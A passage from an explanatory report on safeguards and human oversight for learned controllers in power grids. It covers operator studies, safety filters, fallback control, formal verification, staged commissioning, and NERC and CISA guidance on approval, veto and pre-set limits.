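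Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool gave no poor advice during the test. The results therefore show that operators can use it, but not that they would notice a bad strategy. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, in which they open a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping this step is reasonable when the strategy is familiar, but it removes a chance to spot an unexpected action.

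### One participant in a simulated control room

No public study seems to have measured how often grid operators detect wrong advice from a learned tool, or how well they recover when the tool fails. The closest is a pilot at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022). One participant solved seven simulated grid problems in a replica control room, each with and without recommendations from ACAT, an early prototype based on a neural network.

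The participant took longer with ACAT's recommendations in four of the seven scenarios. In one, the time rose from 468 to 918 seconds, even though the participant had already solved the same problem without help. The new solution was better, however, because it required about half as much change to the grid. The participant was faster with ACAT in the other three scenarios, but in one had remembered the answer.

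ACAT often recommended disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without disconnecting anyone. This shows that a person can reject poor advice, but this advice was easy to recognise as poor. A recommendation to raise the wrong generator's output by 50 megawatts would be harder to catch.

In another scenario, the participant found a complete solution in the study software but left out one step, switching a reactor, when applying it to the simulated live grid. The participant was confident that the remaining action would be enough, but some equipment stayed outside its limits. These results come from a single participant, so they cannot establish an error rate, but they show that an operator can introduce an error after the software has helped find a good solution.

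### RAND's simulation of a partly automated grid

A study by the research organisation RAND, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), examines what might happen if some companies on a grid adopted AI and others did not. The "operators" in its model are power producers and companies that combine the demand of many customers, and the model includes no control-room staff.

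At each step, the model randomly picks one company, which can then change its production or consumption unless it has lost its connection. It chooses option a with probability

exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all its options

Here u is the payoff, which falls sharply if total production and consumption do not match. When T is high, the company almost always chooses the best option but occasionally picks a bad one.

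The researchers modelled four possible advantages of AI, one at a time. A company with AI could consider more options, act more often, lose its connection less often, or choose the best option more reliably. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, from one producer and one demand company with AI up to twelve of each.

Only the first advantage caused trouble. Companies with AI could consider every possible option, while the others could consider only those close to their current one. With three AI companies of each type, the total payoff rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. From six of each type upwards, more and more simulations fell to a much lower payoff and rarely recovered.

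In the model, the companies without AI could not compensate for a large mistake because they could move only in small steps. Suppose a producer with AI suddenly cuts its output by 100 megawatts. If each company without AI can add only 5 megawatts per turn, filling the gap takes 20 turns, and other companies may make further mistakes in the meantime. RAND wrote in its popular account that the companies without AI "struggled to make sense of" the others' unexpected moves, but no company in the model tries to interpret moves.

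The restriction to nearby options also made companies without AI a stabilising influence, because it kept their mistakes small. When the researchers limited the AI companies in the same way, the payoff in the simulations stabilised, but at a lower level than with only a few unrestricted AI companies.

The result is a warning about large, uncoordinated actions, but a weak basis for predictions. The model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures, and RAND could not fully reproduce the earlier model it is based on. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or restricting AI to less critical roles. The simulation supports limiting the size of AI actions more directly than it supports human oversight, because it includes no human supervisors.

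### When automation frees attention

Supporters of automation reply that it gives operators time for larger problems. Researchers at RTE and EPRI argue that grids are becoming too complex and fast for people to run without AI. EPRI's AI director, Jeremy Renshaw, told E&E News that operators are "already stretched to the limit". Spanish operators were similarly stretched on the morning of the Iberian blackout, when they had little time to check the results of their switching.

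The older experiments that Bainbridge reviews partly support this argument. People controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. They planned less deeply when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with them. Automation therefore seems to help most when it takes over routine work while the person deals with a different problem.

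Computer assistance helps much less if the operator has to repeat the software's work. Bainbridge cites a study in which it made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. ACAT's participant found that interpreting the recommendations took longer than solving the problem without them.

Operators have to know which tasks the software is handling, or nobody may take responsibility for a problem. They also have to keep the time the software saves them. If a company uses automation to cut the number of people on shift, each remaining operator may have no more time than before, and fewer people will be there when the software fails.

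### Displays, drills, manual practice and staffing

Better displays can easily solve some of these problems. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. Showing names would have saved that work.

A display should also show how much of its capacity a controller is using, because a good controller can hide a growing problem. Suppose the inverters on a feeder can absorb up to 10 megavars. They absorb 2 at nine o'clock, 6 at eleven and 9.5 at noon, and the voltage stays at 124 volts all morning. An operator who sees only the voltage has no warning until the inverters reach their limit. A display that showed the remaining 0.5 megavars and the controller's next planned action would give the operator some time to respond.

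Confidence figures can help if they are accurate. Recommendations marked as 90 percent certain should be right about nine times in ten, and the company should check this for unusual days as well as ordinary ones. GridOptions instead shows evidence for and against several strategies, so that operators do not simply accept or reject one. The designers expect this to reduce over-reliance, but they have not tested it with bad advice. Software can also prompt operators to think before accepting a recommendation, for instance by asking for their own judgement first. This takes time, so it suits day-ahead planning better than emergencies.

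Bainbridge goes further and argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions using methods and at a rate they can follow, even if this is less efficient. This is feasible for a switching plan, but not for a controller that sends orders every five seconds.

Drills can cover failures that operators rarely meet at work. A simulator session could include wrong recommendations, stale measurements and a controller that stops without an alarm, and the trainers could record how many of these the operators catch. They would need many trials, because an operator who catches all ten planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Planting errors in the live tool would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulators also cannot reproduce faults that nobody has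 thought of, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

Regular manual operation keeps operators' skills in use on the real grid. Bainbridge suggests a short period of it in every shift. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* examined a related idea, alternating control between the person and the computer for set periods. Swissgrid's operators could practise by handling balancing orders manually. If the estimated saving of 20 million euros a year were spread evenly over the day, an hour of manual operation a day would cost about 830,000 euros a year. Practising only in quiet hours would be cheaper but would not prepare operators for difficult ones. Manual practice is impossible for fast frequency response.

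Staffing has to allow for the worst hour, when several automatic systems may return control to operators at once. Rotating people every half hour might keep them more alert, but an operator may need 15 to 30 minutes just to build a picture of the process. It is probably better to have longer turns that combine supervision with active work, such as running studies or planning the next day's switching. Someone on the shift also needs enough free time to help when a colleague has to take over from the automation.

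## Safeguards that work without a human decision

Nobody can take over fast frequency response or review an order from RTE's congestion controller every five seconds, so safeguards for these loops have to be as fast as the controller. Engineers can limit its commands, check its measurements, correct a bad command before it reaches the equipment, switch to a simpler controller, or rely on relays that act independently. People choose and test these safeguards beforehand, but any of them can fail.

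### Limits on the size and speed of commands

The simplest safeguard limits how large the controller's commands can be and how quickly they can change. Suppose a battery can deliver 10 megawatts, but the company allows a new controller to use only 5 and to change the output by at most 1 megawatt a minute. If the controller commands full power, the battery takes five minutes to go from zero to 5 megawatts, which may be long enough for an operator to notice and stop it. A rate limit can therefore put a person back on the loop, but this one would make the battery too slow for fast frequency response.

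Such limits need no model of the grid, so there is little to get wrong. But without a model, they cannot be used to distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. The same 5-megawatt discharge may be fine in the evening but overload a line at noon. The limits also work only on quantities the controller sets directly. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, point out that software can easily hold a generator's settings within limits, whereas voltages and line flows depend on how the whole grid responds.

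### Checks on measurements

A plausibility check takes in a reading, its recent history and sometimes readings from nearby meters. It accepts the reading, rejects it or replaces it with an estimate. Typical checks test whether the value is physically possible, whether it has changed too sharply, and whether it is consistent with nearby readings.

These checks can miss a reading that has stopped changing. On 9 January 2019, the measurements on four lines between Germany and Austria froze. The software that balances generation in Germany, the equivalent of automatic generation control in North America, used the old values. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), frequency on the continental European grid averaged 0.03 hertz too low from 9 to 11 January.

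An error of that size is harmless by itself. But frequency also tends to deviate on the hour, when power plants change schedules. During one evening peak, the two deviations added up and frequency fell to 49.8 hertz. ENTSO-E (2019) reports that the grid was in the alert range for nine seconds. Reserves, and French factories with contracts to reduce their demand, restored the frequency, and the supply was never in danger.

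The controller could not correct itself because its actions did not change the frozen reading. For example, if an area should export 1,000 megawatts over a single line whose meter has frozen at 1,100, the controller reduces generation to lower exports. The true flow falls but the reading does not, so the controller reduces generation again. The frozen value is physically possible and never jumps, so it passes both of those checks.

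A better check rejects a reading that stays exactly the same for too long, because a real flow always fluctuates a little. It must also account for lines that are switched off, which correctly read zero for days. ENTSO-E reports that grid companies have since adopted best practice for detecting frozen measurements in their balancing software, along with data-quality tests and comparisons.

### The safety filter

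A safety filter uses a model to predict what a command would do. It takes in the proposed command and the latest measurements, and returns the permitted command closest to the one proposed. If u is the proposed command, the filter solves

minimise (u′ − u)², subject to Vmin ≤ V(u′) ≤ Vmax and u′ within the device's limits

where V(u′) is the voltage the model predicts for command u′. If u is permitted, the closest permitted command is u itself, and the filter changes nothing.

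Take the solar feeder from the section on voltage control, where meters near the farm read 127 volts at noon and every megavar the inverter absorbs lowers them by 2.5 volts. If the inverter absorbs q megavars, the model predicts

V(q) = 127 − 2.5q

The upper limit is 126 volts, and the inverter can absorb at most 1 megavar. Suppose a learned controller proposes absorbing 0.2 megavars, perhaps to keep losses low. The predicted voltage is then 126.5 volts. The inverter must absorb at least 0.4 megavars to bring it down to 126, so the filter sends 0.4. If the controller had proposed 0.7, the predicted voltage would have been 125.25 volts and the filter would have sent the command unchanged.

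The filter relies on the estimate that each megavar lowers the voltage by 2.5 volts. If the true figure is only 2 volts, the corrected command leaves the meters at 126.2 volts, which is still over the limit. Engineers can allow for this error with a margin. With a target of 125.5 volts, the filter requires at least 0.6 megavars, and the true voltage is 125.8. The margin increases the current in the line and the losses every day, even when the model is right.

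Sometimes no permitted command exists. Suppose the sun gets stronger and the voltage would reach 129 without correction. The inverter would have to absorb 1.2 megavars to keep the voltage within its limit, but it can absorb only 1. The optimisation then has no solution, and a program that stops or repeats its last command could leave the voltage higher than necessary. Engineers therefore usually let the filter choose commands that leave the voltage above the limit, at a very high penalty. In this case the filter commands the inverter to absorb the full megavar, which brings the voltage at the meters to 126.5, and raises an alarm so that another measure, such as cutting the farm's output, can remove the remaining excess.

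*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) tested this kind of filter on a simulated feeder with 33 connection points and five buildings with solar panels and batteries. The buildings had no data about the network, so the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts every voltage from the buildings' actions. Its average error was 0.00138 per unit, or about 0.17 volts on a 120-volt scale. In a test week, the learned controllers with the filter caused no voltage violations. The same controllers without it caused one, and those trained with a different learning method caused three. The filter did not reduce earnings, as the filtered controllers came within 12 percent of the best possible result with perfect foresight, compared with 15 and 16 percent for the others.

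The difference between no violations and one in a single week is weak evidence. A filter matters when the voltage is near its limit, so the company needs to know the largest error there more than the average error. The training procedure also adds random exploration after the filter has corrected the command, so the equipment receives a command the filter hasn't checked. On a live grid, the filter has to be the last step before the equipment.

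### When the model of the grid is wrong

Grid companies often have poor records of their low-voltage lines. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using the layout of a real German grid with simulated future demand. A learned classifier checked the grid for violations. When it reported one, a learned controller reduced solar output, car charging or heat pump use. Both programs received measurements from only a tenth of the connection points.

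The researchers then trained both programs on a model whose line data contained random errors, typically of about 5 percent, and tested them on the correct grid. The classifier missed 119 violations, compared with 4 after training on accurate line data. After the controller acted, 301 cases still had a violation, compared with 60. Sensor noise at the level manufacturers specify raised the number of missed violations only to 15.

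An error in the model is the same every time, unlike sensor noise, which differs from one reading to the next. Here the errors seem to have made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller curtailed too little. Most of the missed violations were small, and even with the wrong model the controller removed about 80 percent of the total violation. The agents in the New England tests tolerated larger errors in line data, perhaps because they had measurements from the whole grid. A safety filter that used the same faulty model as the controller would have approved many of the commands that curtailed too little.

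### Fallback control and independent protection

A fallback controller can take over if the main controller crashes, receives bad data or operates outside the conditions it was built for. A sign of trouble, such as a missed message or a rejected reading, triggers the fallback, which issues commands based on a simpler rule. For example, an inverter might normally receive a new target from the central computer every minute and return to its own volt/VAR curve after three minutes without one.

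Switching to local control can itself cause a disturbance. Suppose the central software has the inverter absorb 0.9 megavars and the local curve would have it absorb only 0.4. When the link fails, the voltage near the solar farm jumps by 1.25 volts. That hardly matters on one feeder, but a communication network failure could make the voltage jump on 200 feeders at once. Switching gradually avoids this. Fallback controllers also rarely run, so a wrong setting can go unnoticed for years unless the company tests them.

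*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) describes a system that uses machine learning for the fallback as well. On a simulated feeder with 123 connection points, learned controllers adjusted three power-electronic links between lines every three minutes. A learned classifier labelled each combined command safe or unsafe, and a second set of learned controllers replaced any command labelled unsafe.

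Nothing checks the replacement. The researchers derive an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but they assume that the classifier would have accepted the replacement, and the bound is no lower than the classifier's average error. In tests, voltages went outside the limits in only about two of 3,840 decisions (0.05 percent), and by no more than 0.004 per unit. A decision took 11 milliseconds with the check and 6 without, so the check is fast enough for almost any voltage controller. But a learned classifier and a learned fallback may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller they are meant to correct, which is a good reason to prefer a simple rule for at least one of them.

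Protection relays avoid this problem because they share nothing with the controller and open a breaker regardless of the software's commands. But they protect equipment, and disconnecting equipment can harm the grid, as it did in the Iberian blackout. Engineers should therefore set a controller's limits well inside the relay settings, so that an ordinary control error does not trip anything.

### An experiment with a runtime shield

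A voltage filter can adjust a value slightly, but a switch is either open or closed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a filter for switching, called a shield. Before each action takes effect, the shield simulates the next step and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. According to the paper's appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a single line or do nothing.

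Malik compared two controllers, each with and without the shield. One was a plain learned controller. The other had two levels, in which a learned upper level chose a goal for the topology and a lower level carried it out. Malik trained them all on a grid with 14 connection points. In the stress test, this grid lost a line at the start of each run. Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. A loading of 1.00 means that a line is at its limit.

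| Variant | Steps survived, stress test | Peak loading, stress test | Steps survived, unseen grid | Peak loading, unseen grid | Vetoes per run, unseen grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain controller | 50 | 1.21 | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Plain controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level controller | not reported | not reported | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

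In the stress test, adding the shield tripled the controller's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 14 percent above the line limit. Losing the line may have overloaded others before the controller could act, and perhaps no single action would then have brought every line back within its limit.

The paper describes what happens after a veto in two different ways. In the main text, the shield looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed, but in the appendix it replaces that action with doing nothing. Doing nothing is a sensible default when the grid is under little stress but not when a line is already overloaded, so the results could depend a great deal on which version was used.

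The full system did best in the stress test, where its shield averaged only 0.25 vetoes per run. Since the shield rarely acted, the result seems to come mostly from the two-level design, but confirming this would require a stress test of the two-level controller alone.

The test of transfer to the unseen grid was too easy to show that the safeguards helped, because the plain controller also survived all 200 steps, with almost the same peak loading as the full system. The shield did lower the two-level controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. The description of the larger grid is also inconsistent, since it gives 118 connection points but only 59 lines, too few to connect them all.

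In every test, the shield used the simulator's own model to predict the next step. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for that model. Because the shield predicts only one step ahead, it can also approve an action that causes an overload ten minutes later.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, whereas a test tries only particular inputs. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) was the first work to apply formal verification to neural networks for power systems. It examined networks that classify a grid's condition as safe or unsafe, on grids with 9 and 162 connection points.

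*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) made the calculation more than 100 times faster than a standard optimisation solver by running it on graphics processors.

The method computes bounds on the network's output. Many neural networks consist mainly of units that return max(0, x). For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute max(0, x) twice and subtract one result from the other, so its output is always zero. A fast verifier bounds each unit separately, with the line x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above, and can therefore prove only that the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If it splits the range at x = 0, each unit is exactly a straight line on each half, and the verifier can prove that the output is zero. A large network may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time and returns a bound that is correct but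 loose.

Giraud and colleagues applied this to neural networks that choose the cheapest settings for a grid's generators. They verified networks for grids with 57 to 793 connection points, and during training they penalised the worst violation that the verifier could not rule out. On the smallest grid, they proved that the network's solutions never overload a line. On the largest, the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05 per unit, but the proof guaranteed only that violations would never exceed 0.35. Without the training penalty, the guaranteed limit was 53 per unit, which is meaningless. Even the 0.35 guarantee is too weak for use on a live grid, because a real voltage that far outside its limits would be disastrous.

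The true worst case lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.35. The proof covers only demand between 60 and 100 percent of nominal on a grid with a fixed layout, so it does not apply after a line has failed. It also applies only to the voltages the network predicts. On the largest grid, the demand implied by those voltages matched the actual demand at individual points by only 85 percent on average for real power and 72 percent for reactive power. The voltages on the real grid would therefore differ from the verified ones.

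In a closed loop, a series of commands can lead to a dangerous state even if each command is acceptable. The stability proofs for frequency controllers address one version of this problem. A barrier certificate addresses another by showing that the grid can never get from its starting conditions to an unsafe state. Suppose a controller halves the voltage error at every step, and passing clouds can add at most 1 percentage point. If the error starts at or below 2 percent, it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 percent after the next step, and the same holds for every later step, so the error can never reach 3 percent.

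Finding such a boundary is much harder with thousands of variables. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check barrier and stability functions with the verifier Giraud and colleagues used. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified an oscillator network with 13,659 variables, but their method requires a monotone system, in which raising one variable never lowers another at the next step. Droop control can give a power grid this property. The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every higher state is unsafe too. This suits an upper limit on line loading better than a voltage that must stay within a range. Like the other proofs, this one applies to the simulator, and the real grid may behave differently.

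### Commissioning in stages

Because proofs and simulations leave these gaps, a careful company would give a new controller authority gradually. It could start with replay, running the controller on recorded data that includes the worst days. Replay is inexpensive and repeatable, but the recordings show how the grid responded to the old controller, so a simulator has to calculate the effect of the new commands, as it did in the Jiangsu tests.

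In shadow operation, the controller receives live data and engineers record its commands without sending them. They can then find problems that do not appear in clean recordings, such as late messages, missing readings and software that crashes after three weeks. The company can also compare each command with what the operator or the existing software did. Engineers cannot tell from shadow operation whether the controller reacts too strongly, because its commands never change the next measurement.

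Approval mode closes that gap, since commands take effect once an operator agrees. The record then reflects the decisions of both the operator and the software. If operators reject one command in 200 and the voltage stays within limits all year, each rejected command might still have caused a violation had the software acted alone. Akter and Nazaripouya similarly warn that their voltage agent's low violation rate during training came from corrected actions and does not by itself show that the agent is safe without correction. The company should therefore simulate every rejected command and count the ones that would have done harm.

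The next stage is a closed loop with narrow limits, perhaps two capacitors on one feeder, on weekdays when the engineers are at work. If the results meet criteria the company wrote down beforehand, it can add feeders, hours and larger commands. RTE also introduced its conventional congestion controllers gradually. A learned controller should also go back at least to replay and shadow operation after retraining, because retraining can change its behaviour everywhere at once.

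### What a clean record proves

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. Suppose none of them is dangerous. If each decision has the same small probability p of being dangerous, independently of the others, the probability of a clean year is

(1 − p)^105,120

This equals 5 percent when p is about 1 in 35,000, or about 3 dangerous decisions a year. A clean year therefore rules out only failure rates higher than that, at 95 percent confidence.

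More data lowers the limit slowly. Ten years without a failure would lower it to about 0.3 failures a year. A company could instead run the controller on 30 feeders for one year. If there were no failures, the limit would fall to about 0.1 failures a year per feeder, but the total across all 30 could still be 3 a year.

The calculation also overstates the evidence for safety, because five-minute decisions are not independent. Twelve decisions in the same sunny hour are almost the same test. If the danger arises only on 20 extreme days a year, a year without failures amounts to 20 tests, and the controller could still fail on up to 14 percent of such days.

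A clean record may not be due to the controller. In one set of simulated distribution-grid tests, *PowerZooJax* (2026) found zero or almost zero voltage violations under familiar conditions for every method, including no control. Differences appeared only when conditions changed. When the permitted range was narrowed from 6 to 4 percent either side of nominal, voltage fell outside it in about 18 percent of steps without control and 12 percent with ordinary droop control. When demand rose instead, the best learned controllers averaged 0.23 steps with a violation per run, compared with 0.33 for droop and 0.93 for no control. Another learned controller, whose training specifically penalised violations, averaged 0.83, only slightly better than no control.

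Real grids change in the same way, as customers install solar panels and the company rebuilds lines. The company therefore has to record the conditions, such as how often the voltage came close to its limit, along with the results. It should also withdraw the controller's authority when the grid moves outside the range of conditions the record covers.

### What checks on a single controller miss

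Two controllers can each pass every check and still cause a violation together. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts is carrying 90, and two batteries at the same end are each about to discharge 8 megawatts through it. Each battery's filter predicts a flow of 98 megawatts, which is correct if the other battery's output does not change, and approves the command. When both batteries discharge, the line carries 106 megawatts.

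One solution is to check the combined command, as the classifier in the study by Hussain and colleagues does. The devices must then be able to communicate, and they need either a common owner or an agreement between their owners. Another solution is to give each battery half of the spare capacity. Both can then add 5 megawatts without communicating, but if only one of them needs to discharge, 5 megawatts go unused. Engineers can also make one loop much slower than another, so that the fast one settles before the slow one acts.

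These measures work only for interactions that somebody has foreseen. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, so a test of one plant or controller would not have shown the whole sequence. Joint simulations can help, but manufacturers often keep their control software secret, so the company may have to use simplified models of it.

A filter also can't catch a wrong measurement if it uses the same reading as the controller. If a voltmeter shows 124 volts when the true value is 127, the controller may raise the voltage further and the filter will allow it. The frozen measurements of January 2019 gave two controllers wrong data, one for the German part of TenneT's grid and one for the German control block. A second meter helps only if it has its own sensor and its own communication link.

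Deliberate manipulation makes this worse because an attacker who can alter measurements may choose values that pass the plausibility checks, while random faults usually produce values that look odd. Companies therefore need to secure the communication links and restrict who can change limits and settings. They should also keep some protection that takes its measurements directly from the equipment, so that false values in the control room's data cannot affect it.

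## In, on or out of the loop: the positions and the rules

Limits, filters and fallback controllers restrict what a controller can do, but somebody still has to decide whether it may act on its own. Regulators, grid companies and software suppliers disagree about this. Some want a person to approve every action. Others would let the software act while a person watches and can veto. A third group would have people approve limits and tests beforehand, then let the software act within those limits. Some also argue that no new arrangements are needed, because grids have always been automated.

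### Approving every action

In a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, NERC favoured operator approval, with the operator having the final input. The paper distinguishes three modes: active control, in which the software itself acts on the grid; co-pilot, in which it works alongside the operator; and decision support, in which it supplies information or recommendations. The white paper is guidance, so NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring it.

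When Choi and colleagues designed eGridGPT, they argued that a person should make the decisions because a person can be held legally accountable and software cannot. Operators may also have information that the software lacks, for instance that a crew is about to start work on a line. Making the decisions also keeps operators in practice for emergencies. ERCOT similarly sees machine learning as decision support that helps operators make faster and better-informed choices at critical moments.

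Approval covers only the actions that software proposes. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the Texas body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards, Dziho (2026) advised human review of all AI recommendations and demonstrated a small model that looks for voltage problems. The model classified 45 connection points on a test grid and flagged 18 as at risk. Two of these were false alarms, which a reviewer might catch. But the model missed 5 of the 21 points that were at risk, and nothing would prompt a reviewer to check those.

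NERC also warns in its white paper that approval can turn into habitual clicking, which fits the experiments on overreliance on automation. This is a serious problem for the accountability argument, because the log would record a person's approval of each command even if nobody had examined any of the commands. The company might also have left out other safeguards because it was counting on that person.

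Whether approval is worth having depends on how often the software is wrong and how much an error costs. Let e be the share of commands that are harmful, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from one harmful command. Each review costs r in working time, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share w of the good commands, at a cost of g each time. Approval pays if

e × c × L > r + (1 − e) × w × g

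Suppose one voltage command in 200 is harmful and costs 20,000 euros, and the reviewer catches half of them. The benefit of approval, on the left side, is 50 euros per command. If a review costs 10 euros and the reviewer wrongly rejects one good command in 50 at a cost of 500 euros, the right side is about 20 euros, so approval pays. If better software reduces harmful commands to one in 2,000, the benefit falls to 5 euros and approval costs more than it saves. For a transmission switching action that could cause a loss of 5 million euros, the benefit would still be 250 euros if only one action in 10,000 were harmful. The case for approval weakens as software improves, but much more slowly where a single mistake is very expensive. It also weakens if reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer, because c falls along with e.

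People cannot approve each action in a loop that acts every few seconds. A consistent supporter of human approval can reply that conventional controllers, not learned software, should run those loops. At present this would sacrifice little performance in fast frequency response, where the learned curve that Cui and colleagues designed brought only a modest gain in simulation.

### Watching with a veto

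Swissgrid's autopilot and Oracle's voltage software in automatic mode act first, and the operator checks afterwards. The main advantage is that routine work does not have to wait for a busy operator.

If the operator does nothing, the software acts under a veto rule but waits under an approval rule, and neither rule is always safer. During the Iberian blackout, leaving reactors disconnected while the voltage rose was dangerous, so a scheme that acted by default might have helped. Waiting for approval is usually safer before opening a coupler on a transmission grid, because the grid can usually survive another few minutes in its present state and the wrong switching action could overload a line at once.

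People are bad at monitoring automation for long periods, which is the main objection to relying on a human veto. A company can reduce the problem by having the software pass unusual cases to a person, but the software then has to detect those cases.

### Approving limits and tests beforehand

Emerald AI, whose software coordinates reductions in data centres' power demand, offers a commercial version of advance limits. Its head of product, Mansi Shah, describes the arrangement in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, how often the utility may request reductions and how long each may last. The data centre also sets hard floors to protect critical computing work. When the utility sends a request, the software works out how to meet it with computing, cooling, batteries or backup generators.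 Shah stresses that the utility keeps full authority over when to request a reduction.

Such terms limit the total effect as well as each command. If a data centre agrees to reduce its demand by at most 20 megawatts, for at most two hours at a time and ten times a month, the software can never withhold more than 400 megawatt-hours in a month, whatever commands it sends. Both sides can judge that figure before they sign. Emerald AI sells this software, so it has an interest in presenting the arrangement as sufficient. But grid companies already supervise conventional fast controllers, including Britain's frequency response batteries and RTE's congestion controllers, in much the same way.

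Advance approval is the only form of human control that works at any speed, and it gives people time to run studies and consult each other before deciding. But it requires them to foresee what could go wrong. An operator who reviews a plan may notice a combination of events that nobody included in the tests. In slow loops, a company that relied on pre-approved limits alone would give up the chance to catch such problems for little benefit.

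### The view that nothing new is needed

Protection relays, governors and automatic generation control have acted for decades without human approval. On this view, it would be odd to require approval for a learned controller that does the same job as a governor, and regulators should focus on what a device can do to the grid, whatever method its designers used. The Spanish and British blackouts partly support this view, because the equipment that wrongly disconnected generators was conventional, and strict rules for AI alone would not have covered it.

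Hardly anyone seems to defend the strongest version of this view in print. Dziho, who holds a milder version, describes AI as applied statistics and computing at scale, and advises companies to fit it into the existing NERC standards, including the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards on cybersecurity. This is an argument against a separate rulebook, not against supervision, since Dziho also wants human review.

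Existing rules apply to learned controllers but do not always fit them. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) points out that CIP standards require strict access control, change management and vulnerability assessment, which a company may struggle to provide if its models are updated frequently or run with little human oversight.

The comparison with old automation is also much weaker for slow loops. Nobody ever approved a governor's response, but until recently people decided which reserve to order or which coupler to open. Automating those decisions gives software a job that people used to do, and the company needs a reason to think the software does it safely.

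### The positions at different speeds

The table applies the three forms of human control to loops that grid companies run today.

| Loop | A person approves each action | A person watches and can veto | People set limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast frequency response, about a second | impossible | too late for the event | works |
| French congestion control, every 5 seconds | impossible | could at most stop the controller | works |
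| Swiss balancing orders, every 15 minutes | possible, but takes time operators lack on busy days | about 2.5 minutes for each order | works as a threshold for automatic orders |
| Voltage settings, every few minutes to an hour | practical for a few feeders | practical, since most changes are reversible | works |
| Transmission switching, planned hours ahead | practical | weak, because one action has its full effect at once | possible with a list of studied actions |

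Companies can combine these positions, as Swissgrid does with its threshold and its later checks. It is sensible to choose a position for each action rather than for a whole system. A voltage optimiser, for example, could adjust inverters by itself but need human approval before it switches a device that takes five minutes to become available again.

### NERC's work since the white paper

NERC has not turned its preference for operator approval into a binding standard. Its *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), an August 2026 draft, names AI tools among the main subjects for the next three years, along with computing loads and cloud services. NERC lists nine projects that it expects to finish drafting before it changes its procedures for writing standards. Some cover third-party cloud services and the effects of computing loads on the grid, but none covers AI control.

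A binding standard would probably take years. The new procedures will not be fully in place until the second half of 2027, and companies often vote against draft standards. In 2026, 82 percent of first ballots and 59 percent of third ballots failed. A standard that required approval of every AI action would also have to define AI, and a broad definition could cover automatic equipment that has worked safely for decades.

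### Guidance from the security agencies

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers power grids as well as water works, factories and other plants.

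The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also advise involving operators and engineers in decisions about critical actions. They are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Such models can invent plausible but false information, and their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. Under this advice, a tool like SEA-IT should not decide by itself which overloaded line to relieve first, but it could explain alarms to an operator.

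The agencies also expect companies to prepare for an AI system's failure by making sure they can bypass or replace it and return to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should set the thresholds for doing so in advance. For example, if a voltage controller normally keeps 99.9 percent of readings within limits, the company could return the feeder to local control whenever the figure falls below 99 percent over a day, without waiting to find out why. Such rules catch gradual decline but not a single disastrous command, so they cannot replace a check on each command.

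Two other pieces of the agencies' advice matter particularly for closed loops. Companies should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. That makes a learned controller hard to justify on a feeder that already has a working optimiser. Companies should also prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI system no permanent way back in. A forecasting tool can work this way, but a controller that sends commands every few minutes needs a path to the equipment, which an attacker might also use. The agencies do not forbid such a path, since they discuss active control elsewhere, but a company that builds one gives up a protection they recommend.

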